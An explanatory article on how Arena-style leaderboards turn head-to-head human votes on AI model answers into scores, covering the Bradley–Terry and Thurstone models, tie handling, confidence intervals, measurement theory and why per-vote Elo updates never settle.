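# Uncertainty and adaptive sampling in rankings of AI models from head-to-head human votes

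## How head-to-head votes become scores

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write open-ended answers, and most of the requests people give them have no answer key. One way to compare models is to have a person type a request, read answers from two different models and pick the better one. A statistician can use many thousands of these votes to calculate a score for each model and rank them. The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena.

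A ranking of AI models from head-to-head votes, like an opinion poll, rests on a sample, so every score carries some error and a lead of a few points may be luck. Statisticians have studied head-to-head comparisons since the 1920s, and their methods give estimates of this error. The same methods can help a website choose which two models to show the next visitor to reduce the error quickly.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 models and a total of 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena also runs separate leaderboards for web development, search, images and video. In June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major AI lab uses the rankings. By then, Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena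 Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's *FAQ* explains that developers also enter unreleased models under codenames. They can test several variants before choosing one to publish.

### What happens in a battle

A battle is one comparison between two anonymous models. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes the steps. The visitor types any prompt, the two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer. A visitor who cannot decide may send follow-up prompts to the same pair before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, then draws two new models.

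Arena counts only the votes that people cast before they see the models' names, because a famous name could sway the verdict. Votes from another mode, in which visitors choose the two models themselves, stay out of the public rankings. A model can still reveal its identity by naming its maker in an answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that set out the platform's methods, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used keywords to filter out conversations where this happened.

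Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare answers rather than grade each one out of ten because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric. A strict grader's six may be a generous grader's nine, yet the two can easily agree on which of two answers is better. The drawback is that a vote does not record how good either answer was or how wide the margin was, so a battle between two superb answers looks the same in the data as one between two poor answers. The interface has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", but the scoring treats them the same.

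### The Bradley–Terry model

Scores are based on win probability, the chance that one model beats another in a battle drawn from a stated population of prompts and voters. The population is part of the definition because different voters with different prompts could produce different win probabilities for the same two models. On Arena, the population is the site's visitors and whatever they type. In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted 77% of the conversations as English.

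With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, and each pair has its own win probability. Nobody could read such a table, and many of its cells would be nearly empty. The Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, replaces the table with one number per model. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$, and $\xi_i$ and $\xi_j$ for their scores. Then

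$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\xi_i-\xi_j, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_i-\xi_j)}}.$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a win, so the left-hand formula sets the logarithm of the odds equal to the difference in scores. Equal scores give even odds. Score differences add along a chain of models, so the odds multiply. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Each result gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so the formula predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for A against C, a win probability of 69%, even if there have been no battles between A and C.

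Most of the method's power, and much of its risk, comes from this. Each of A's battles helps to place A relative to every other model. But the 69% is deduced from an assumption about how preferences behave. Between 1927 and the 1970s, psychologists and statisticians worked out what must be true of people's choices for that assumption to hold.

Arena calculates scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable. With these scores, each model's predicted wins across all its battles add up to the number it actually won. A model with a middling record against very strong opponents can therefore score higher than one that mostly beat weak opponents, even though its win percentage is lower. Arena has used this method since December 2023. Before that, it adjusted scores after each vote, as in chess ratings.

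### Elo points

The chess connection survives in the units. Leaderboards usually show scores in Elo points, after the rating system that chess federations use, and on that scale a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}, \qquad R_i=\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\xi_i+\text{constant}.$$

One unit of natural log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 Elo points. Arena describes its conversion as multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000, which it calls "a purely cosmetic transformation". The fitting code in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) already includes the factor ln 10 in the regression, so its coefficients are in base-10 log-odds and the two conversions agree.

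| Gap in Elo points | Odds for the higher model | Win probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The gaps near the top of the board are much smaller than most of these. On Arena's list of 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. That 7-point lead gives Carbon a win probability of 51.0% against Argon. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493, and the leader's win probability against it is 54.9%. The differences become plain to a casual user only much further down the list. For example, the leader should win 78% of the time against the small model Granite 4.1 8B, which has 1,305 points.

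### Anchoring

Both formulas contain only differences between scores. Adding 50 points to every model's score leaves each predicted win probability unchanged, so votes cannot determine whether the leader has 1,527 points or 1,577, and whoever computes the scores has to choose a zero point by convention. Chiang and colleagues set the score of one model to 0. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, made the scores of all models sum to 0. The leaderboard has used an anchor, which is a model with a fixed score. In the graphs of LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the open model Mixtral 8x7B stays at 1,114 and every other score is relative to it.

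An anchor makes leaderboards from different months comparable, provided that the anchor model does not change and the crowd judges it in much the same way. It does not make the scores an absolute measure of quality. The scores also require a chain of battles linking every model to every other, which no convention can replace. If one group of models had only fought among themselves, the votes would give no information about where that group ranks relative to the rest.

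### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses, so Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. This rule appears in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the December update from LMSYS, the academic group that then ran the site. The published code applies the same weighting by counting a win as 2 and a tie as 1 for each side, and it treats "both are bad" votes as ordinary ties. A "win probability" on Arena is therefore the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie.

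Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls scores together. If 100 votes produce 41 wins, 35 losses and 24 ties, the first model has 53 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of 21 Elo points. Without the ties, it has 41 wins out of 76, a lead of 27 or 28. Arena's scores show the same effect. In mid-November 2026, its top model had 1,526 points and another Google model, in ninth place, had 1,497, a gap of 29. On the version of the board that leaves ties out, they had 1,550 and 1,514, a gap of 36. The vote counts on the two boards suggest that about a quarter of the votes for these models were ties, which is roughly the share needed to widen the gap that much. Both gaps are valid, but they measure slightly different things, so a reader who compares scores across boards has to know which rule each board uses.

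Statisticians have also built models in which a tie is an outcome of its own. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one in 1967, in which the judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference between two competitors falls below a threshold. With strengths $\pi_i=e^{\xi_i}$ and a tie parameter $\nu\ge 1$, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\nu\pi_j}.$$

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

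$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}.$$

Under both formulas, ties become rarer as the difference in strength between competitors grows, but at different rates. If each formula is set so that evenly matched competitors tie a quarter of the time, then when one competitor is ten times as strong as the other, the tie rate drops to about 9% under Rao and Kupper's formula and to 16% under Davidson's.

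Ameli and colleagues tried both on Arena's votes and found errors above 10% in the predicted ties. They attributed these errors to using a single tie parameter for every pair of models. They instead gave each pair its own threshold, calculated by adding a contribution from each of the two models. To limit the number of parameters, they derived these contributions from a short list of numbers per model. The errors in fitting ties fell by two orders of magnitude, and the fit to wins and losses improved by a comparable amount. Some of that gain is expected from adding parameters, and a better fit to ties need not change the order of the models. Arena has kept the simpler approach at the centre. The leaderboard code that LMArena released offered the Bradley–Terry model and an extension for features such as the style of an answer.

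### How much chance is in a score

Suppose two models are evenly matched and nobody votes for a tie. Each battle is then like the toss of a fair coin. After 100 votes one expects 50 wins for each model, but 45 or 56 would surprise no one. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error, and for a share of wins $p$ after $n$ independent votes it equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05,$$

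or 5 percentage points. Near an even match one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so the standard error of the gap between the two models is about 35 Elo points. That is as large as the whole distance between first and fifteenth place.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error, using a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. The 95% describes the method, because any particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't. In a case like this one, the interval extends about two standard errors either way, which is 10 percentage points, or 68 Elo points.

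The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. For a 7-point lead like Gemini 4 Carbon's to equal two standard errors, the two models would need nearly 10,000 votes in direct battles against each other. Arena's 9.2 million votes, spread evenly over all 90,951 pairs, would come to about 102 per pair, the same situation as in the coin example. The board can separate models only because the Bradley–Terry model pools the evidence, using all of a model's battles against hundreds of different opponents to estimate its one score.

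The pooled intervals are close to what the coin formula gives when applied to all of a model's votes together. In mid-November, Arena gave its top model 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,273 votes, and the next model 1,522, plus or minus 5, from 20,779. The coin formula gives margins of plus or minus 10.4 and 4.7. For the models with the most votes, the published intervals are somewhat wider than the formula's. The actual calculation also has to allow for uncertainty about the opponents.

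This uncertainty affects ranks unevenly. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models with higher scores, so a one-point change can move a model several places when many scores are close together, while a 20-point change may not move it at all if no other score is nearby. In mid-November, the intervals for the two leading models overlapped almost completely, so Arena showed each with a possible rank from first to third.

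### Three sources of doubt

The most familiar reason to distrust a score is that it is based on too few votes. This is the problem that standard errors measure, and the easiest to fix, because it only requires collecting more votes.

Even a large number of votes can be gathered unevenly. A model may have faced mostly weak opponents, or collected its votes in a month when visitors were asking different things. In LMSYS's 2023 ranking, the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had 1,201 points and the June version that replaced it had 1,152, a gap well outside the chance error for models with thousands of votes. People may have preferred the March version, but uneven voting could also explain the gap. The March version had left the site in the summer, so it had never faced the models that arrived afterwards, and the visitors might have changed since. LMSYS put it back and collected about 1,000 new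 votes, in which it still did well. This made uneven voting a less likely explanation for its lead, though LMSYS left the question open.

People's preferences also may not fit on one scale. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 60%. If all three pairs meet equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by ten percentage points each time. Another million votes would shrink the confidence intervals to almost nothing but would not reduce this error.

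## 1927 to the 1970s: when comparisons yield a scale

In the 1920s psychologists wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of a child's handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago described how to place such things on a scale using only judgments of which of two is better. Over the next fifty years, psychologists, mathematicians and economists worked out when such a scale exists and what its numbers mean. The conditions they found for a scale to exist involve only the probability that each item beats each of the others, so they apply to language models as well as to handwriting.

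### Thurstone's law

Thurstone began from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two specimens on several occasions will not always choose the same one. He supposed that each look at a specimen produces a reaction somewhere on a scale of perceived excellence, that the reaction varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks the specimen with the higher reaction. Specimens far apart on the scale rarely swap places, while close ones often do. The share of judgments each one wins therefore indicates the distance between them:

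$$S_1-S_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical reactions to the two specimens, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the standard deviations of those reactions, and $r$ the correlation between them. Thurstone defined his scale so that the reactions follow the normal distribution, and a table of that distribution converts the win share into $x_{12}$. A win share of 60% gives 0.253, and one of 90% gives 1.282.

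If every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observations. With one correlation for all pairs, an experimenter needs at least five specimens, which supply ten win shares for nine unknowns. Thurstone went on to simpler versions. The simplest, his Case V, has no correlation and gives every specimen the same spread $\sigma$:

$$p_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i-S_j}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\right),$$

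where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the normal distribution below $x$. Statisticians usually mean this version when they speak of Thurstone's model. He recommended it only for rough work, and warned against assuming equal spreads without testing them. A language model that answers brilliantly one time and badly the next has a wide spread, but Case V treats it like a steady one.

Thurstone meant the law mainly for one person who judges each pair many times. Arena's votes come from a large crowd, which is closer to his Case II. Case II assumes that the reactions of different people also follow a normal curve. He thought this assumption was safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices".

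The unit of the scale is the spread of the reactions, so if voters became twice as erratic while the answers stayed the same, every gap would shrink by half. Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that the law still allows checks of internal consistency. For example, if A is 0.25 units above B and B is 0.25 above C, comparing A with C directly should give a gap of 0.5.

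### Playing strengths and odds

At about the same time, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo was working out how to rate chess players. He gave each player a positive number, which he called *Spielstärke*, or playing strength, and in 1929 he published the formula

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

With $\pi_i=e^{\xi_i}$, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

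Zermelo's method for calculating the strengths is simple enough to do by hand. It starts with any positive guesses and uses them to predict how many games each player should have won. It then multiplies each player's strength by the actual number of wins divided by the predicted number, and repeats the process with the new strengths. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that these steps lead to the maximum-likelihood strengths from any starting point, if those strengths exist.

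In Zermelo's formula, unlike Thurstone's, odds multiply along a chain. The statistician I. J. Good derived the formula from this property in 1955. Hamilton and colleagues describe a later argument by Thomas Jech that makes the property plausible. Suppose A and C can be compared only through B. A counts as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, C counts as the winner if C beats B and B beats A, and any other result is left undecided. When A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A wins with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and C with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The odds are therefore 2.25 to 1, the product of the 1.5-to-1 odds in each comparison. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". People who see A and C side by side may notice a difference that neither comparison with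 B brought out.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula from an assumption about choices among any number of options. According to his choice axiom, the relative chance of picking one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. If $p_T(i)$ is the chance of choosing $i$ from a full set $T$, then the chance of choosing it from a smaller set $S$ is

$$p_S(i)=\frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k\in S}p_T(k)}.$$

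When $S$ has two members, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A standard objection to the axiom is the red bus–blue bus problem, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom implies that the commuter will now drive only a third of the time, but a real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the remaining trips between the buses. Similar options also cause problems in head-to-head comparisons, and AI developers release many similar models.

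The Bradley–Terry model also fits Thurstone's account of varying reactions. If the reactions follow the lopsided, bell-shaped Gumbel distribution rather than the normal distribution, the win probabilities match Zermelo's formula exactly.

### Representation and uniqueness

By the 1960s measurement theorists were treating this as an instance of a general problem. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divided the problem into two steps. The first is to show that numbers can represent the observations, and the second is to determine how much freedom remains in choosing those numbers.

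A representation theorem shows that if observations meet certain conditions, some set of numbers reproduces them. For example, people can compare the lengths of rods by laying them side by side, and can join rods end to end. If these operations behave sensibly (for instance, a longer rod stays longer when the same piece is added to both), people can give each rod a number so that longer rods have larger numbers and the number for joined rods is the sum of their individual numbers.

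For the Bradley–Terry model the condition is the product rule, by which the odds around any cycle of three models multiply to 1:

$$\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}\times\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}}\times\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}}=1.$$

To prove this, we assume that no probability is 0 or 1. We give A a strength of 1 and every other model a strength equal to its odds of beating A, so B has strength $p_{BA}/p_{AB}$ and C has strength $p_{CA}/p_{AC}$. By the product rule, the ratio of these two strengths equals $p_{BC}/p_{CB}$, as Zermelo's formula requires for B against C. The same reasoning works for every other pair, so each model's odds against A are enough to reproduce the whole table.

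A uniqueness theorem states which other sets of numbers would do equally well. The only arbitrary step in the proof was to give A a strength of 1. Starting A at 2 would double every strength, and the only change allowed is to multiply every strength by the same positive number. Strengths are therefore a ratio scale, like weight, where only the unit is arbitrary. Scores are logarithms of strengths, so doubling the strengths adds the same constant to every score. Suppes and Zinnes call this a difference scale, where only the zero is arbitrary. On an interval scale, such as everyday temperature, the size of the unit is arbitrary too, and an ordinal scale conveys only the order.

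The type of scale depends partly on the formula one chooses. Suppes and Zinnes gave six formulas that turn the same win probabilities into numbers, some with a ratio scale, others with an interval or difference scale, and argued that the choice between them was only a matter of convenience. One could square every strength, change Zermelo's formula to match and still make the same predictions. Saying that A has twice B's strength therefore means only that A wins two battles out of three, not that A's answers are twice as good in any other sense.

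### What a gap of 50 points means

A statement about scores is meaningful if it stays true under every change that the uniqueness theorem allows. On the Elo scale, the only such change is adding the same number of points to every score. A 50-point gap therefore stays the same and predicts the same win probability.

Percentages of scores fail this test. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points on Arena's November list, 10% more than a model with 1,388. If Arena lowered its anchor by 1,000 points, the two would have 527 and 388, a difference of 36%. No vote would have changed, and Carbon would still win 69% of their battles. The percentage therefore depends more on Arena's choice of zero than on the models. Suppes and Zinnes make the same point about temperature. The statement that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's has no clear meaning until someone names the scale.

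Two gaps in score can be compared because their ratio does not depend on where the zero lies or how large a point is. In November, the 34 points between first and fifteenth place were about five times the 7 points between first and second. The order of the models stays the same under any change that keeps larger scores larger. But these comparisons describe the real win probabilities only if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Otherwise, a 50-point gap near the top of the board could correspond to a different win probability than the same gap near the bottom.

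### From an order to a scale

The product rule is a strict condition, and weaker ones support weaker kinds of ranking. The weakest condition in common use is weak stochastic transitivity:

$$p_{AB}\ge\tfrac12\ \text{ and }\ p_{BC}\ge\tfrac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{AC}\ge\tfrac12.$$

If this condition holds for every three models, one can list the models so that each wins at least half of its battles against any model below it, though the list doesn't show how far apart they are. Singh (1976), in *A Note on Paired Comparison Rankings*, proposed a statistic for estimating such a list from votes. For each pair that a candidate list orders against the majority vote, the squared vote margin is divided by the number of votes, and the statistic is the sum of these values. A list that contradicts only narrow majorities gets a low total.

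Strong stochastic transitivity also limits the size of the win probability:

$$p_{AB}\ge\tfrac12\ \text{ and }\ p_{BC}\ge\tfrac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}).$$

The strong condition requires a better model to do at least as well as a worse one against any third model. Similar models can violate it. Suppose a developer corrects one flaw in a model, and voters who see the two versions side by side pick the corrected one 90% of the time because they otherwise look alike. Each version also wins 51% of its battles against a rival with a completely different style. These results satisfy the weak condition but violate the strong one, which would require the corrected version to beat the rival at least 90% of the time. In Thurstone's terms, voters' reactions to the two versions are highly correlated, and Case V leaves out correlation.

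The quadruple condition compares pairs of models with each other:

$$p_{AB}\ge p_{CD}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{AC}\ge p_{BD}.$$

Under the quadruple condition, if A is at least as likely to beat B as C is to beat D, then A is at least as likely to beat C as B is to beat D. This must hold if win probability depends only on the difference between two scores and grows with it, because $S_A-S_B\ge S_C-S_D$ can be rearranged as $S_A-S_C\ge S_B-S_D$. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gerard Debreu showed that the condition is also sufficient when the options are varied enough to fill every gap in the probabilities between them. The result is an interval scale and a rising curve that turns score differences into probabilities, which may be Thurstone's, Zermelo's or another. A leaderboard has a finite number of models, so it always leaves gaps, and the condition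 is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

The quadruple condition implies strong stochastic transitivity. A model has even odds against itself, so if $p_{AB}\ge\tfrac12$, then $p_{AB}\ge p_{CC}$, and the condition gives $p_{AC}\ge p_{BC}$. Likewise, if $p_{BC}\ge\tfrac12$, the condition gives $p_{AC}\ge p_{AB}$.

A clear order does not guarantee that a scale of differences fits. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each 60% of the time, while A beats C 65%, B beats D 80% and A beats D 85%. The order is clear because every better model does at least as well as a worse one against the rest. On a scale of differences, A would be as far above B as C is above D, since both win 60% of the time. The gap from A to C would then equal the gap from B to D, so A would beat C as often as B beats D, but the rates are 65% and 80%.

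The product rule is stricter still because it also fixes the shape of the curve. A table for 427 models has 90,951 win probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces the table from 426 score differences, so the other 90,525 numbers must follow from the product rule. In 2025 and 2026, researchers examined how far votes on language models depart from this rule.

### Telling the two curves apart

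Thurstone's model satisfies the quadruple condition but not the product rule, and Suppes and Zinnes found no comparably simple equation that characterizes it. The two models differ when predicting a third result from two known ones. If A beats B and B beats C, each 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 69.2% of the time. Thurstone's model adds the two distances of 0.253 to get 0.507, which corresponds to 69.4%. The last column of the table gives the number of votes on A against C at which the difference between the predictions equals two standard errors, assuming that the first two win probabilities are known exactly.

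| A over B, and B over C | A over C, Bradley–Terry | A over C, Thurstone | Votes needed to tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | about 376,000 |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | about 2,800 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | about 1,000 |

Arena has an average of about 102 votes per pair of models, so votes between closely matched models are practically useless for choosing between the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone curves. The choice also makes little difference for those pairs, and Hamilton and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone fits are usually very similar. The choice matters more for lopsided pairs. If A beats B in 90% of battles and B beats C in 90%, then C beats A in about one battle in 82 under Bradley–Terry and one in 193 under Thurstone.

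A cycle rules out both models. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the odds around the cycle multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 instead of 1. On the Elo scale, a 60% win probability corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, so going from C up to B, then A, then back to C would put C about 211 points above itself. No assignment of scores can do that, whatever curve turns differences into probabilities. Even weak stochastic transitivity fails, so there is no correct order, and fitted scores depend on how often each pair met.

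### When finite scores exist

Even if win probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, a particular set of votes may not produce finite scores. Suppose a new model wins all of its first ten battles against a single opponent. If the new model's score is 400 points higher than the opponent's, the chance of ten wins in a row is 39%. At 800 points it is 91%, and at 1,200 points it is 99%. A larger score always makes these votes more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

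The mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition for finite scores in 1957. For every way of dividing the models into two groups, some model in each group must have beaten some model in the other. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from winner to loser for every result, there must be a path along the arrows from any model to any other. An undefeated or winless model breaks this condition. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the example of the 2008 season of American football's NFL, in which the Detroit Lions lost every game. Thurstone's model fails in the same circumstances. On Arena a tie counts as half a win for each side, so a single tie can supply the missing arrow.

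One remedy is to add a small fraction of a win to both sides of each pair, but the size of the fraction can change the ranking. Yan describes four competitors for whom adding 0.1 of a win between every pair gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3, while adding 0.5 gives 1, 4, 2, 3. This happens partly because the method invents results between competitors who never met. When Yan added wins only to pairs that had played, the order stayed the same for every amount tried, from 0.001 to 2.

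Yan's method still needs a chain of comparisons that links everyone, regardless of who won. In *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, Kaiser and Serlin found the same requirement when they fitted scores by least squares.

How much a chain of comparisons reveals depends on the assumptions about pairs that never met. Crippa and Fedchenko (2024) showed that a connected set of comparisons determines the whole ranking under the Bradley–Terry model, but only part of it under strong stochastic transitivity. For example, suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats D 55% and C beats D 80%, and no other pairs have met. Strong stochastic transitivity allows either A or C to be the better model. Under Bradley–Terry, the product rule gives A odds of 2.33 × 1.22 = 2.85 against D. C's odds against D are 4, so C should beat A 58% of the time, although no voter compared them.

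### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced a simpler check, which requires no scores at all. One judge compares every pair of $n$ items once, without ties, and the statistician counts the circular triads: sets of three in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the formula. If item $i$ wins $s_i$ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

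$$T=\binom n3-\sum_{i=1}^n\binom{s_i}{2}.$$

In a set of three items that is not circular, exactly one item beats both of the others. Adding up the pairs of items that each item has beaten therefore counts every such set once, and subtracting this sum from the total number of sets of three gives the number of circular triads. Suppose five items have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. There are 10 sets of three, and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, which leaves two circular triads. The largest number possible is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for odd $n$ and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for even $n$, which for five items is 5. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the actual number to the largest possible number, here 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

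We can test whether a judge is doing better than guessing by comparing the number of circular triads with the number expected by chance. The three comparisons in a triad have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, so guessing makes a quarter of all triads circular on average. With five items that is 2.5, so a judge who produces two has given almost no evidence of doing better than guessing. Even perfect consistency would occur by chance 12% of the time with five items, and 0.24% of the time with seven.

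A judge whose choices rarely contradict one another in one run can still produce different rankings across runs. Pokharel and colleagues had three language models decide which of two emergency patients, or of two homeless households, should come first. Llama's judgments had the fewest circular triads, but Qwen's rankings agreed most closely from one run to the next.

Circular triads can also be counted on a leaderboard, using the majority winner of each pair, but the result is harder to interpret. Three equally good models will form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. A table can also be free of cycles and still break the product rule. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time, there is no circular triad, but under Bradley–Terry the first two rates imply that A should beat C only 69% of the time. The fitted scores don't reveal a cycle either,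 because they depend only on how often each pair met and on each model's total wins, and reversing all three results of a circular triad leaves those totals unchanged.

A crowd's votes can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. Thurstone worried about groups split in this way. Distinguishing such a group from a crowd of confused voters would require the same people to judge all three pairs, but Arena draws two new models after every vote.

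## 2023: ratings updated after every vote

When Chatbot Arena opened in the spring of 2023, its founders rated language models with the Elo method, which chess federations use to rate players. Arpad Elo devised the method, and the US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960. It updates ratings after each game using only the two players' current ratings and the result. Chatbot Arena's founders stopped using it after seven months because its ratings depend on the order of the votes and never converge.

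### The update rule

Before a battle between A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula turns their current ratings into an expected result $E_A$ for A. After the vote, A's rating moves towards the actual result $S_A$, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss:

$$R_A'=R_A+K(S_A-E_A).$$

B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant $K$, known as the K-factor, sets the size of the step.

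Suppose A has 1,000 points and B has 1,100, so A's expected result is 0.36. With K = 32, a win raises A's rating by 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points to 1,020.5, and B drops to 1,079.5. A loss lowers A's rating by 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points. If A wins 36% of the time, its gains and losses cancel out on average.

Chess federations usually set K at 32 for novices and 16 for masters. The Arena code in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* uses K = 4, which would raise A's rating by 2.6 points for the same win.

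### From chess to chatbots

Anthropic was already reporting Elo scores for language models in 2021. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), contractors compared pairs of models, and the researchers fitted one score per model to the win rates. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at every turn. The researchers discarded choices the workers were unsure about and calculated the scores by maximum likelihood.

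Anthropic therefore reported scores on Elo's scale but computed them by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, as Arena does today, instead of using Elo's update rule. Bai and colleagues also doubted that leads between models always add up. They expected that if A led B by two units of log-odds and B led C by two, A's real lead over C would be less than four.

LMSYS cited Anthropic's paper when it announced Chatbot Arena on 3 May 2023, but LMSYS updated its ratings after every vote. It wanted a method that could rank many models without comparing every pair, place a new model after relatively few battles and put all the models in a single order. The Arena had nine open models and 4,700 votes from its first week. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, led with 1,169 points, and StableLM came last with 858. By 19 June the site had 42,000 votes, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023).

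### Why the rating never settles

Consider one model whose opponents all have fixed ratings equal to its true rating. It wins half its battles. Let $x$ be the error in its current rating. When $x$ is small, the expected result is close to a straight line:

$$E\approx\tfrac12+bx,\qquad b=\frac{\ln 10}{1600}\approx 0.00144.$$

Putting this into the update rule gives the error after the next vote:

$$x'=(1-Kb)\,x+K\left(S-\tfrac12\right).$$

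The first term shrinks the old error slightly, by 0.6% at K = 4. The second adds a new random error of $K/2$ points up or down. The next vote does not depend on the current error, so the variances of the two terms add. In the long run the variance $V$ stays the same from one vote to the next, which means

$$V=(1-Kb)^2V+\frac{K^2}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V\approx\frac{K}{8b}=\frac{200K}{\ln 10}\approx 87K.$$

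The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 19 points at K = 4 and 53 points at K = 32. More votes do not reduce it, because each one adds as much new error as the rule removes. Battles against stronger or weaker opponents are more predictable, so they add less noise but also correct the rating more slowly, and the standard deviation stays about the same.

The last column of the table uses the coin formula for standard errors to calculate how many votes against the same opponents would make a fit to all the votes equally precise.

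| K | Standard deviation | Battles for an old error to halve | Votes for equal precision in a full fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 points | 481 | 1,390 |
| 4 | 19 points | 120 | 347 |
| 16 | 37 points | 30 | 87 |
| 32 | 53 points | 15 | 43 |

At K = 4, a model's rating after 16,000 votes is no more precise than a rating from a full fit to 347 of them. On Arena, the opponents' ratings also fluctuate, which reduces precision further.

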